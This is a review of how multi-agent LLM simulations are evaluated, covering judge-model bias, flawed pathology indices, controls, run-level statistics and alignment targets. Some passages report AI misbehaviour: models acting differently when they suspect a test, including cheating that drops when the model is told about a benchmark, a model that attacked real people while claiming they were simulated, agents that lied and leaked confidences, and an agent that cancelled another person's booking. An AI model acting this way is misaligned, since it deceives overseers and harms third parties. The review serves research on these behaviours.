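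### How reliable judge models are

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest recent test, with about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers that human experts had compared, the models matched the human verdict 79–85% of the time, but κ was only 0.38–0.51. Correcting for chance explains only part of this gap, since 85% agreement would still give a κ of 0.70 if guessing were right half the time. The percentages leave out pairs that people called a tie, but κ apparently includes them, so the models probably did badly on ties.

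Some judges were consistent but biased. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a test–retest reliability above 0.95, but they favoured answers in a particular position. Qwen chose its preferred position 69% of the time, when it should have done so 50% of the time because every pair appeared in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no such bias. A judge's rank on one task also did not reliably predict its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers.

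A score can therefore change just because the experimenter replaced the judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that stronger judges were less biased but still biased. Swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of the verdicts from the smallest model tested and 14.7% of those from MiniMax-M2.7, one of the best.

Asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict helped very little, because the judge tended to repeat its errors. The smallest model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Mixing different models also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. However, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a mixed panel of small judges matched human raters more closely than one large judge did.

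The program that runs the judges can also distort scores. When Yang and colleagues had judges debate each other, the program recorded any unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and did not count how often this happened. Accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points during the debates, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the arguments. They advise others to save the raw replies.

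Two other weaknesses matter especially for simulated conversations. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* notes in its review of earlier work that judges tend to favour text they wrote, partly because it is familiar. A judge might therefore be too generous to agents that run on the same model. Chehbouni and colleagues review evidence that judges follow their own reading of the criteria and confuse separate ones, such as fluency and relevance. A judge scoring "cooperation" might similarly confuse it with friendliness.

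Most of this evidence concerns single answers or pairs of answers. Following ten speakers through fifteen turns is a different task, so researchers still need to label some of the actual transcripts, even when benchmark results are good.

### Opposite effects in English and Japanese

Fukui's study relies entirely on word lists, and its dramatic results deserve close inspection. Fukui, a psychiatrist who treats sex offenders, has often seen patients learn the language of remorse without changing their behaviour. He tests whether safety instructions have a similar effect on AI agents, making them talk about protecting one another while the group gets worse.

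The residential facility also demands sexual disclosures on the fourth turn, and near the end the group must choose someone to expel into freezing weather. In Study 1 (150 runs), Fukui gave the safety instruction to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the agents, in English or Japanese. Study 2 (1,174 runs) covered 16 languages, and Study 3 (180 runs) added an instruction to address people by name. These three studies used Llama 3.3 70B, and Study 4 (80 runs) tried two other models.

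A program measured how much of each conversation was private monologue (text in brackets or between asterisks), how much was sexual and how much was protective. It converted each measure into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below an average, and combined the three into a Collective Pathology Index and a Dissociation Index:

CPI = z(monologue) + z(sexual content) − z(protective speech)

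DI = z(monologue) + z(protective speech) − z(sexual content)

A high CPI is supposed to indicate a group that withdraws into private thought, lets boundaries collapse and stops protecting its members. A high DI is supposed to indicate insight without action: the agents say the right things and have misgivings, but don't act on them. These were the average CPIs in Study 1:

| Agents with the instruction | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
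|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.27 | 0.32 | 0.10 | −0.39 | −1.22 |
| Japanese | −0.52 | −0.34 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The instruction lowered CPI in English (Hedges' g = −1.84 for 100% against 0%) and raised it in Japanese (g = +0.77 for the same comparison). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

The English effect is large, but the Japanese one is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 1.92. Study 1 was also exploratory, although the abstract describes all four studies as preregistered (with hypotheses recorded in advance). In Study 4, CPI fell in English with both GPT-4o-mini (g = −1.21) and Qwen3-Next-80B (−0.62, not significant). In Japanese it fell slightly with both, but not significantly. Fukui accepts that the Japanese reversal has appeared only in Llama.

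### What the two indices measure

CPI and DI contain the same three quantities with different signs. Adding them gives:

CPI + DI = 2 × z(monologue)

If the amount of monologue stays the same, DI is therefore just CPI with the sign reversed. Any instruction that makes a group more protective and less sexual will raise its DI, even if it works perfectly. Consider two invented groups, with all values as z-scores:

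| | Monologue | Protective speech | Sexual content | CPI | DI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | +1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Group B | +1.5 | +1 | +0.5 | +1 | +2 |

The agents in group A object openly, and the sexual demands fail. Those in group B talk warmly about looking after one another, go along with the demands and keep their doubts to themselves. Only group B shows anything like dissociation, but both groups have a DI of 2.

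The same problem affects Study 2's main result, that DI rose in 15 of 16 languages. Fukui divided the languages into those where CPI rose and those where it fell, and reports how each component changed when all the agents got the instruction:

| Average change | Eight languages where CPI rose | Eight languages where CPI fell |
|---|---|---|
| Monologue | +0.50 | −0.06 |
| Sexual content | −0.23 | −0.20 |
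| Protective speech | +0.08 | +0.27 |
| CPI | +0.19 | −0.53 |
| DI | +0.81 | +0.42 |

In the languages where CPI fell, monologue hardly changed. DI rose because the agents became more protective and less sexual, which was the purpose of the instruction. In the languages where CPI rose, the agents also became less sexual and slightly more protective, and these groups scored worse only because monologue increased.

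Fukui notices that monologue explains the difference and interprets the monologue as inner conflict that the agents cannot act on. There may be a simpler explanation in the instruction, which contains a self-monitoring protocol that begins "Before every response, you must internally verify" and lists three questions about possible harm and social pressure. An agent that wrote out these checks in brackets would be following its instructions, and both indices would count this against the group.

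Refusals also fit poorly with CPI. When the facility ordered physical contact, agents in fully instructed Japanese groups refused 74% of the time, compared with 37% in English groups. Fukui thinks the Japanese refusals were weaker because they appealed to everyone's welfare and didn't confront anyone. That may be right, but CPI doesn't measure the quality of a refusal.

The theory behind DI is also hard to disprove. DI fell with GPT-4o-mini, which wrote almost no monologue, and Fukui concludes that the index doesn't work for this model and that the model's dissociation may be hidden. If a high DI indicates dissociation and a low one may indicate hidden dissociation, no result could count against the theory.

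The study contains better evidence of a gap between words and actions. In fully instructed English groups, agents often refused at the fifth and sixth turns (37–75%). When the group had to decide on an expulsion, they stated their opposition but mostly complied, with refusal rates of 11% and then 2%. A measure of dissociation could count the agents that object to a harmful act and then take part in it.

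### How the scores were normalised

A z-score depends on which runs are averaged. According to the general methods section, Fukui computed z-scores for Studies 1 and 3 "within each condition × language cell". That would give every condition an average of zero and hide all the differences between conditions. Since the averages in Study 1 are not zero, Fukui must have used another method.

Normalising scores across all five conditions within a language would make that language's averages add up to zero. The English averages have a mean of 0.02, which is close to zero, but the Japanese averages have a mean of 0.12. The section on Study 1 doesn't describe the normalisation, so the exact procedure is unclear. The effects of −1.84 and +0.77 could still be sound, because each compares two conditions in one language. But if Fukui normalised the languages separately, comparing a CPI of 1.00 in Japanese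 with one of −1.22 in English can't show which groups behaved worse.

In the second phase of Study 3, normalisation produced an uninformative result. The three Japanese conditions have average CPIs that add up to exactly zero, as they would if Fukui had normalised them together. The only English condition has an average CPI and DI of exactly 0.000. A condition normalised against itself always averages zero, so these scores don't support Fukui's interpretation that the extra instruction did neither harm nor good in English.

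Study 2 avoids this problem by using a fixed baseline for all languages, but some of its figures conflict. The paper lists Dutch as having the largest increase in CPI, 1.87, while its table of averages shows a rise from −0.001 to 0.192. The listed change for English, −2.49, matches Study 1, whereas Study 2's averages show a fall of 1.03. The list and the table agree on the direction of change for all 16 languages, but most of the effects are much smaller than the list suggests. Fukui also reports that the changes in CPI did not overlap between the two groups of languages, which was guaranteed because the languages were grouped by that change. A preregistered analysis found no significant overall effect of the instruction in the eight languages where CPI had risen, so "backfire" is too strong for most of them.

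### English instructions and translated word lists

The agents got the safety instruction in English even when they spoke another language. Fukui reasonably chose this because companies usually write such instructions in English and translating them would have introduced differences in quality. The choice makes the experiment realistic, but the Japanese-speaking agents had to follow an instruction in a different language from their conversation. Fukui acknowledges that this could explain the reversal even if Japanese culture and conversational habits played no part. Deciding between the explanations would require testing the same instruction in Japanese, which none of the studies did.

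Fukui chose word lists because they are reproducible and free of a scorer's prejudices. People labelled 200 randomly chosen utterances, and κ was above 0.85 for all three measures. This is high, but the sample would have only about 12 utterances per language even if it covered the 16 languages evenly. A language model translated the lists from English. Fukui writes in the methods section that no native speaker reviewed the translations, but in the supplement mentions consultation with native speakers.

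Misclassifying a single word can greatly change a score. Fukui also compared how often agents used group words, such as "together", and words for individuals. GPT-4o-mini often wrote *minasan*, Japanese for "everyone", and the program counted it as an individual's name because it ends in the honorific *-san*. After Fukui corrected this, the ratio of group words to individual words rose from 1.4 to 1,555.

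Fukui argues that gaps in the keyword lists don't bias comparisons within a language, because every condition uses the same list. This holds only if the instruction doesn't affect the agents' choice of words, and it probably does. For example, "dignity" is both in the instruction and among the keywords for a refusal on principle, so an agent may be counted as refusing on principle for repeating its prompt.

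Fukui also uses the word lists to explain the Japanese result, arguing that protective speech in Japanese mostly appeals to group harmony and leaves the person causing harm unchallenged. Such appeals made up 89% of protective utterances in Japanese and 41% in English. But the program checked for harmony first and put each utterance in only one category, so "Takeshi has a right to say no, so let's support each other" would count as harmony and not as a defence of Takeshi. Human raters or a judge model, once checked as described above, could label the two parts separately.

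### Measuring how a debate unfolds

CPI and DI add up words from a whole conversation. Like final agreement, they don't measure who influenced whom. Pitre and colleagues developed process measures that use the agents' stances in every round, scored from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A judge model rates the reasoning in each message from 0 to 1, and this rating, q, determines how much a change of stance counts.

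- Engagement is the average change of stance from one round to the next, multiplied by q.
- Responsiveness is how often agents move closer to the previous average of the others, weighted by q.
- Influence asymmetry is 0 if all agents are equally influential and 1 if one agent has all the influence. An agent gets credit whenever another agent moves closer to the stance it held in the previous round.
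- Balance is high if the agents converge gradually, and low if they converge all at once or keep moving together and apart.

The formulas for asymmetry and balance are:

asymmetry = 1 − H(p) / log A

balance = (1 − C_max / C_total) × (1 − V / (T − 2))

Here p is each agent's share of the total influence, H(p) is the entropy of those shares (a measure of how evenly they are spread), and A is the number of agents. C_total is how much the standard deviation of the stances falls over the debate, and C_max is its largest fall in one round. V is how often the standard deviation switches between falling and rising, and T is the number of rounds. A tiny constant prevents division by zero.

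Two invented debates with three agents show what these measures add. Both start with the same stances and end in unanimity, and every message has a q of 1:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Asymmetry | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitulation | 2, 0, −2 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Compromise | 2, 0, −2 | 1, 0, −1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

In the capitulation, two agents adopt the view of a third, which never changes its position. A study that measured only final agreement would give both debates a perfect score.

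The measures can mislead when read one at a time. Agents that never change their stance get a perfect balance of 1, because there is no sudden convergence to penalise. In the compromise, the agent in the middle gets half of all the influence, although the others might have reached that position without listening to it. Engagement is higher in the capitulation (1.0) than in the compromise (0.67), so the process measures rely on the judge model to detect that the agents gave in without good reasons, and they share the weaknesses of such judges.

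Pitre and colleagues tested the measures by deliberately spoiling debates. When they told one agent to dominate, the score for evenly shared influence fell by 83%, and the other three scores fell by 26–34%. Stubborn agents mainly reduced engagement, and early convergence mainly reduced balance. These differences are good evidence of discriminant validity. However, when agents agreed without evidence, responsiveness fell by only 31%. Responsiveness measures movement towards the group, and agents that simply conform also move towards it.

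The researchers also showed people pairs of debates about city planning or politics and asked which had the better deliberation. The average of the four process measures matched the majority's choice 70–75% of the time, compared with 56–63% for a judge model's overall score and 51–57% for consensus. With 60 pairs per topic, each figure has a margin of error of more than ten percentage points, but the order was the same for every model. The comparison favours the process measures because the researchers told people to consider engagement, responsiveness and fair influence. The results show that the formulas match what people mean by these words, but they don't show that debates with high scores lead to better decisions.

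Multiple-choice questions with known answers provide some evidence on decisions. When most agents were wrong at first, debates with high process scores reached the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for those with low scores. Part of this difference is automatic, because a wrong majority can't recover unless someone changes their answer, and changing an answer raises engagement. Accuracy also stopped improving, and sometimes fell, at the highest process scores.

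Pitre and colleagues designed the measures for discussions in which every participant should have an equal say, such as a simulated meeting of residents, developers and officials. In a group with one well-informed member, high asymmetry may just mean that the others sensibly listened to that member.

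## Showing that interaction caused the result

Even a valid score doesn't show what produced the behaviour it measures. If a group of agents behaves worse than a single agent, the agents may have influenced one another, but the group may also have had different instructions, more computation or bad luck. A small 2025 study, in which agents looked after the survivors of a plane crash, had most of these problems, as the paper acknowledges.

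### The island-crash study

The agents had robot bodies and woke on a remote island with ten simulated human survivors, whom they had to keep alive until rescue. Each survivor had levels of health, hunger and thirst, and traits such as medical training or a short temper. At each step, the program updated the island, sometimes triggered a scripted event such as an animal attack or a fight, and let the agents act. A language model then narrated what happened from each agent's point of view. Three runs had one agent and three had a team of three. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

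The researchers grouped the agents' actions into types and compared how often each occurred. Nearly 70% of the lone agent's actions counted as crisis leadership. After a fight between two survivors, it announced a chain of command without consulting anyone. The teams sent many messages, took smaller actions and often duplicated work. They sometimes let the survivors make decisions, such as who should get water first, but they also presented control as assistance. At one point, team members contradicted one another about who was still alive.

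The researchers couldn't tell whether their findings came from chance, differences in the set-up, or a real effect of working in a group. Their notes suggest that the set-up explains some of them. The agents had no way to discuss anything with the survivors, so the prompt emphasised acting over seeking consensus, which may have encouraged the lone agent to give orders. The contradictions about who was alive probably came from the narrating model, which gave the agents inconsistent accounts.

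Teams and lone agents also differed in other ways. A team had three robots, while a lone agent had one. If messages to teammates counted as actions, they would also lower the percentage of a team's actions that were commands. A run ended after 30 steps or as soon as any agent judged the situation resolved, so a team had three chances per step to end it early.

### Comparisons that remove rival explanations

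| Compare the interacting group with | Rival explanation removed |
|---|---|
| The same agent alone | The model behaves this way without company |
| The same group without messages | The agents would have changed anyway |
| An alternative with equal computing effort | The group simply generated more text or made more attempts |
| An alternative with equal powers to act | The group could see or do more |
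| The same group with roles shuffled | One role, or one place in the speaking order, produced the result |
| Groups with other models, wordings and sizes | The result belongs to one particular set-up |

An agent tested alone needs the same prompt as the agents in the group. Otherwise, the prompt's wording may cause any difference between their results. For example, Gemini's verdicts on Reddit quarrels changed with the wording, before it had read any other model's reply.

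Removing the messages shows how much agents change by themselves, as the no-discussion control did for opinions on electric vehicles. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) uses a single-step version, in which an agent gives an estimate and then either reads another participant's estimate or is only asked to reconsider. On the island, agents would still have some influence on each other without messages, because an agent would notice that a teammate had used the last bandage.

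A message also adds text to the prompt, and any extra text might change an agent's answers. In *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (Liu, 2026), five GPT-4o agents repeatedly gave probabilities for different kinds of gender stereotype, and Liu measured how far each agent's answers moved between rounds. Summaries of the other agents' answers reduced this movement by 20% compared with isolated agents, while irrelevant Wikipedia text did not reduce it, so the content of the summaries mattered. But the program also showed each agent its own earlier answer and told it how to weight that answer against the summaries, for example 60% for its own and 40% for the others'. Liu acknowledges that seeing its own answer again might have made an agent's answers move less. The weighting instruction is a bigger problem, because agents that average when told to may not follow their peers without being told.

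### Equal effort and equal powers

Agents that talk to each other for 30 rounds may change just from writing that much text. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, separated the effect of interaction from the effect of writing. They created groups of eight identical agents, gave half of them one private briefing and half another, and had agents with the same briefing discuss a budget in pairs. Each agent answered a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to the budget, before and after the discussion. For comparison, some agents got the briefing but had no discussion, and others wrote private reflections using the same number of model calls.

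The table gives the difference in how far the questionnaire scores moved, added up over five personality traits, with 95% confidence intervals for the last row:

| Comparison | Community grants | Workforce budget |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion minus briefing only | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Private writing minus briefing only | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Discussion minus private writing | 0.23 (−0.03 to 0.48) | 0.20 (−0.10 to 0.51) |

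Private writing reproduced about three-quarters of the apparent effect of discussion, and the effect of discussion beyond that may be zero. Comparing discussion with the briefing alone would have led readers to attribute the whole 0.92 to conversation. Despite the paper's title, the experiment shows more clearly that long histories change agents than that agents change each other.

Extra effort can also raise accuracy without any interaction. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) recalculated results from an earlier study in which a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and five debating agents were right 71.5% of the time. A majority vote among five separate answers, with no debate, reached 74.7%. Whether debate appears to help or harm accuracy therefore depends on whether it is compared with one answer or with the vote. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*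 (Tran and Kiela, 2026) found that single agents matched or beat groups on questions requiring several steps when both used the same number of thinking tokens. Extra effort could affect an alignment score in the same way if, for example, an agent notices a possible harm only on a second look.

Counting agents underestimates a debate's effort, because agents also read one another's messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many separate answers would use the same number of tokens:

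equivalent answers = KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

Here K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the share of tokens in a single attempt that are in the answer rather than the prompt. Each agent reads only the previous round's messages. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, a debate uses as many resources as 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20 separate answers. The vote among five answers beat the debate with fewer resources, which is enough to rule out a benefit from communication over voting in those results. To show a benefit, the debate would have had to beat an alternative that used at least as many resources.

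A fair comparison for the island team is a single agent with the same actions and information, which means it controls three robots, takes three actions per step and reads all three accounts of events. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages can't add information about the right answer if every agent already has the same evidence, although they may still help agents process it. But the island agents each read a different account, so a team may have gained from having more information than a single agent.

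### Shuffling roles and changing the set-up

If one model always plays the buyer and another always plays the seller, researchers can't tell whether their behavior comes from the model or the role. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore had two model families swap sides across 160 negotiations. The research on shared language used a similar method when it recombined pairs, changing partners instead of roles.

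Li and colleagues also saved each finished transcript and asked agents to identify a negotiator's top priority. The negotiator's partner was right 51% of the time and an outside reader 54%, so taking part gave no measurable advantage. An outside reader was right 67% of the time when given private payoffs that matched the negotiator's, but 52% when given different ones. The transcript was the same in both cases, so the difference could not have come from what the negotiators said. It suggests that the reader partly assumed the negotiator wanted what it wanted.

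The wording of agents' instructions can matter as much as their interaction. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a workplace in which agents assign tasks on behalf of the employees they represent. Alice and Carol have each told colleagues in confidence that they refuse to work with Bob, who has harassed them, but one of them has to work with him. With no instruction about confidentiality, 71% of the open-weight agents representing the two women revealed what they had said in confidence. A general instruction to keep secrets reduced this to 29%, and a strong, specific instruction reduced it to 1%.

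*Network Topology Does Not Matter* presents the same estimate in a neutral, confident, hesitant or wordy message. The wordy version helps to check whether a confident message persuades because of its confidence or its length. Experiments also need to vary group size, since the naming game's bias could change direction as groups grew.

### A better island experiment

A redesigned experiment could score ten scripted decisions per run, such as how to ration water, and count how many the agents leave to the survivors. These are invented averages for four conditions:

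| Condition | Decisions left to survivors |
|---|---|
| One agent with one robot | 2.0 |
| One agent with three robots | 4.0 |
| Three agents without messages | 4.5 |
| Three agents with messages | 6.0 |

The original comparison, between the first and last rows, would show a difference of 4. Of this, 2 would come from the extra robots and effort, 0.5 from dividing control among separate agents, and only 1.5 from the messages.

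For this to work, every agent needs the same instructions about deferring to survivors and the same ability to talk to them. The program should show all agents who is alive, and all runs should last 30 steps. In the three conditions with three robots, agents should have the same number of actions and the same token budget, with private reflection replacing messages where necessary. A further condition could replace teammates' messages with ones saved from the same step of another run. If agents behaved the same way with the saved messages, their behaviour would depend on receiving a teammate's message at that point, not on a real exchange.

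The researchers planned to do more runs, add a second scenario and match the conditions more closely. Using two models and two wordings of the prompt in every condition would also show whether the effect of messages depends on the model or the wording.

### Why the run is the unit of analysis

Everything said in a run shares a history. If a fight breaks out on the second step, it can affect every later remark, so the remarks are not separate pieces of evidence about how teams behave. The within-run correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is the share of the total variation in a score that comes from differences between runs. If any two utterances in a run are equally correlated, the number of independent utterances that would carry the same information is:

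effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For a run with 150 utterances and ρ = 0.2, the effective number is 150 / (1 + 149 × 0.2) = 150 / 30.8, or about 4.9. Longer runs hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 5. Even with ρ = 0.05, the 150 utterances count as only about 18 independent ones.

More runs help even when the total number of utterances stays the same. With ρ = 0.2, three runs of 150 utterances provide about as much information as 15 independent utterances, while thirty runs of 15 provide about as much as 118, although both designs produce 450 utterances. However, short runs are not useful for studying slow changes.

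A test that ignores the correlation and treats every utterance as independent will produce too many false positives. With 150 utterances per run and ρ = 0.2, it would report a significant difference between two identical conditions more than 70% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

The simplest remedy is to calculate one score per run and compare those. Zheng and colleagues average the scores of the eight agents in each run. Taraz and colleagues use counts of individual agents only descriptively, because the two agents that want to avoid Bob are competing for the same task. More complex statistical models can include every utterance while allowing for differences between runs, but they can't make up for having few runs.

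Three runs per condition are too few for a conventional significance test on run scores. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and 2 of those put the three highest scores in one group and the three lowest in the other. Even if every team scored higher than every lone agent, the two-sided p-value would therefore be no lower than 0.10. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the standard deviation between runs, an experimenter needs about 17 runs per condition, or about 64 if the difference is half as large.

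### Preregistration and variation between runs

Simulations are easy to repeat with a new prompt or score, so researchers have many chances to find something by accident. With 20 independent measures and no real effects, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 64%. Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, main measure, analysis, number of runs and exclusion rules before collecting the data. The island researchers defined their types of action after seeing what the agents had done. That is a reasonable way to explore, but testing those types requires new runs.

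The choice of main measure can decide the result. Zheng and colleagues used three measures unrelated to the agents' discussion. All three met their criteria in the workforce scenario, but only the personality questionnaire did in the grants scenario. The paper names the questionnaire as the main measure, but they did not preregister that choice externally. For comparisons of computing effort, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends also declaring in advance which resources will be matched.

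Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, complain that studies often present a few selected transcripts and seldom report how much runs vary. An average can hide this variation. If teams leave five of ten decisions to the survivors on average, every team may have left about five, or half the teams may have left none and the other half all ten. The second pattern would suggest that early events push a team one way or the other. Plotting every run's score would distinguish these patterns. Experimenters should also report runs that crashed or produced unreadable answers.

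### Agents that suspect a test

An effect of interaction may occur in a simulation but not outside it, partly because models often suspect they are being tested. Taraz and colleagues often saw agents voice this suspicion in their simulated workplace. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that when Anthropic audited its model Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for awareness of being tested, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Scores of 6 or higher were meant to show that the awareness influenced the model's behavior.

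Models don't always behave differently when they suspect a test. cheema uses "evaluation invariance" for the degree to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting how often Mythos 5.2 showed awareness of being tested, but not how much this changed its behaviour or in which direction.

Simulations may underestimate harm or overestimate it. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models on simulated robot tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning suggested it was aware of a test, and in 39% when it didn't. Awareness may not have caused the difference, since an obviously dangerous request might both raise suspicion and prompt a refusal. But Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied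 did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use.

Telling a model about the test gives better evidence of cause. Hsu and Arnesen found that stating only that the agent was being evaluated had no significant effect, but naming the right objective improved results substantially and naming a wrong one made them worse. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment that added a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed. The two results may be compatible, because the added sentence also hints at what the benchmark measures.

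If one condition looks more like a test than the other, a group effect could be due to agents suspecting that they are being tested. An agent that voices this suspicion may also pass it on to the rest of the group. It is better to report how often suspicion occurs in each condition than to drop every run in which an agent voices it, because the messages may have caused the suspicion, and the remaining runs would no longer be comparable. It also helps to repeat all conditions while telling the agents that they are being tested. If the difference between conditions remains, unequal suspicion is a less likely explanation.

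An agent's belief that nothing is real doesn't excuse what it does either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated an incident in which a model under evaluation tried to attack real people unconnected to its task. In simulated replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

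### Scripted pressure

A dramatic script may lead models to role-play. They have learned from many stories in which a closed facility like Fukui's leads to cruelty, and may be continuing the plot. An experimenter can test for this by keeping the choice of whom to exclude but removing the drama, for example by having an office committee decide whom to leave out of a project. If agents give in to the majority equally often in both versions, the story's genre probably isn't the cause.

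Scripted pressure is less of a problem for showing that something can happen than for estimating how often it does. In *Trilemma*, 135 open-weight agents tried to keep their employee away from Bob, and 107 of them gave false or misleading reasons, though nobody had told them to deceive. But the researchers had deliberately removed other ways out and made another agent keep demanding explanations, so the figure is not an estimate of how often office agents lie. Agents also take harmful steps that nobody requested when there is no script. Taraz and colleagues cite a real case from August 2026, in which a man asked whether his agent could move him up the waiting list for a gym class and the agent cancelled another member's booking.

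### The debate over long-running worlds

Some developers think that short, controlled tests are the wrong model altogether. The company Emergence AI built Emergence World, a virtual city where agents have lasting memories, vote on proposals and can use more than a hundred tools, some of which break the rules. It ran five worlds in parallel, planned to last 15 days, with ten agents in each. Huxiu's *Emergence AI发布Emergence World测试* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, gives the outcomes:

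| Model | Recorded crimes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | The society lasted all 15 days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All died by day 7, having run out of energy |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | All died within four days |
| Mixed | not given | Three agents survived |

Huxiu attributes these differences to the models' training and built-in priorities. With only one world per model, the differences could also be partly due to chance. One surviving Claude society is statistically compatible with any survival probability from about 3% to 100%. The hundreds of crimes in the Gemini world aren't independent observations, because they share a history. Gemini's and Grok's agents both committed about 46 crimes per day, but only the Grok society collapsed, so the crime rate alone can't explain the collapse. The comparison also can't show how much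 the agents influenced one another, because no world ran without communication.

Emergence defends long runs by comparing conventional tests to exams, which have discrete tasks and clean conditions. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the company argues that agents need time to interact, learn and develop before their behaviour resembles how they would act in the world. This is a good reason to watch agents for longer, but a long simulation can be as unlike deployment as a short one.

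Some failures do need time to appear. Kozobarich (2026), in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed the AI Village, where 27 agents work on shared goals for eight hours a day, and describes it as a field site, not a controlled experiment. The agents regularly summarize their memories. A summary may record that an agent checked a document but omit its doubts about the check. Later sessions then inherit the claim without the doubts, and other agents may build on the mistake. A fifteen-turn conversation would probably be too short to show this.

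Li and Tao, who are more sceptical of simulated societies, argue that agents can play a role convincingly without making decisions as a person in that role would, and that rules, scheduling and access to information may determine the outcome more than the agents' conversations do. The objection about human decisions is much weaker when the research is about AI agents themselves, because the same models can run in the simulation and in deployment. The objection about rules and scheduling still applies, since a company's agents may have supervisors, access limits and customers that the simulated city lacks.

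Li and colleagues take a middle position. They treat the validity of a simulation as an empirical question and argue that researchers need known facts to check it against. Their negotiators reached agreement 96% of the time and sounded competent. But in 77% of deals, they missed the one issue on which both sides wanted the same thing, which is no better than choosing at random among deals acceptable to both sides. The researchers could detect this only because they had fixed the negotiators' preferences in advance.

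Researchers can also restart a simulation from the same point, which is impossible with a real society. If the Grok world begins to collapse on its second day, they could save its state and start 20 copies in which the agents can exchange messages and 20 in which they can't. They would have to record and replay live news and weather so that every copy got the same input. A difference in survival between the two groups would show that messages affected the outcome from that point on in that world. To find out whether messages matter in general, researchers would need to repeat the experiment in other worlds, then check whether the result also holds in records of agents at work.

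## Choosing a notion of alignment for a research question

A well-controlled experiment can show that messages changed what a group did, but not whether the change was an improvement. Judging that requires a notion of alignment, and researchers who choose different notions can reach opposite conclusions about the same conversation.

### One debate, five verdicts

Suppose four agents, each acting for one resident of a street, debate whether the council should pay for a park (+1) or for road repairs (−1). Each agent starts with its resident's stance. After the debate, all four support the park, and the council builds it. As a compromise, the council could instead have built a smaller park and repaired the worst stretch of road.

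| Resident | Agent's stance before | Agent's stance after | Payoff from the park | Payoff from the compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +0.8 | +0.7 | 10 | 6 |
| Ben | +0.6 | +0.7 | 10 | 6 |
| Carl | −0.6 | +0.5 | 0 | 6 |
| Dina | −0.8 | +0.5 | 0 | 6 |

Carl wanted a smoother drive. Dina uses a wheelchair and can't get along the road in its present state.

| Notion | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Rises from 0 to 1 |
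| Compatible goals | Goal conflict falls from 0.67 to 0 |
| Fidelity to the assigned stance | D is 0.65 and S is 0.5 |
| Good outcomes for the group | Average welfare is 5, where 6 was available |
| Acting on human values | Fails a norm that everyone should be able to use the street |

The debate was a complete success by the first two notions, but the goal conflict among the residents is still 0.67 if they haven't changed their minds, and nobody asked them to. The conflict among the agents disappeared because two of them stopped representing their residents. The averages also don't show that Carl and Dina lost, since their agents moved by 1.1 and 1.3 while Ana's and Ben's moved by only 0.1.

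The compromise is better here on both welfare and the access norm, but the two can conflict. If the park were worth 14 each to Ana and Ben, average welfare would be 7 and regret would be 0, even though Dina still couldn't use the road.

### What Dina's agent should be aligned with

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets for an AI system, mainly for the case of one person and one agent. The table applies each target to Dina's agent and adds Gabriel's main objection.

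| Target | What Dina's agent might do | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Argue for "road repairs", even if the plan leaves a kerb she can't cross | Literal obedience can defeat the purpose, as when King Midas turned everything he touched to gold |
| Expressed intentions | Press for a street she can use | Intentions can be misinformed or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | Infer from her behaviour that she rarely goes out, and give the road low priority | People adapt to deprivation, and some of their choices harm them |
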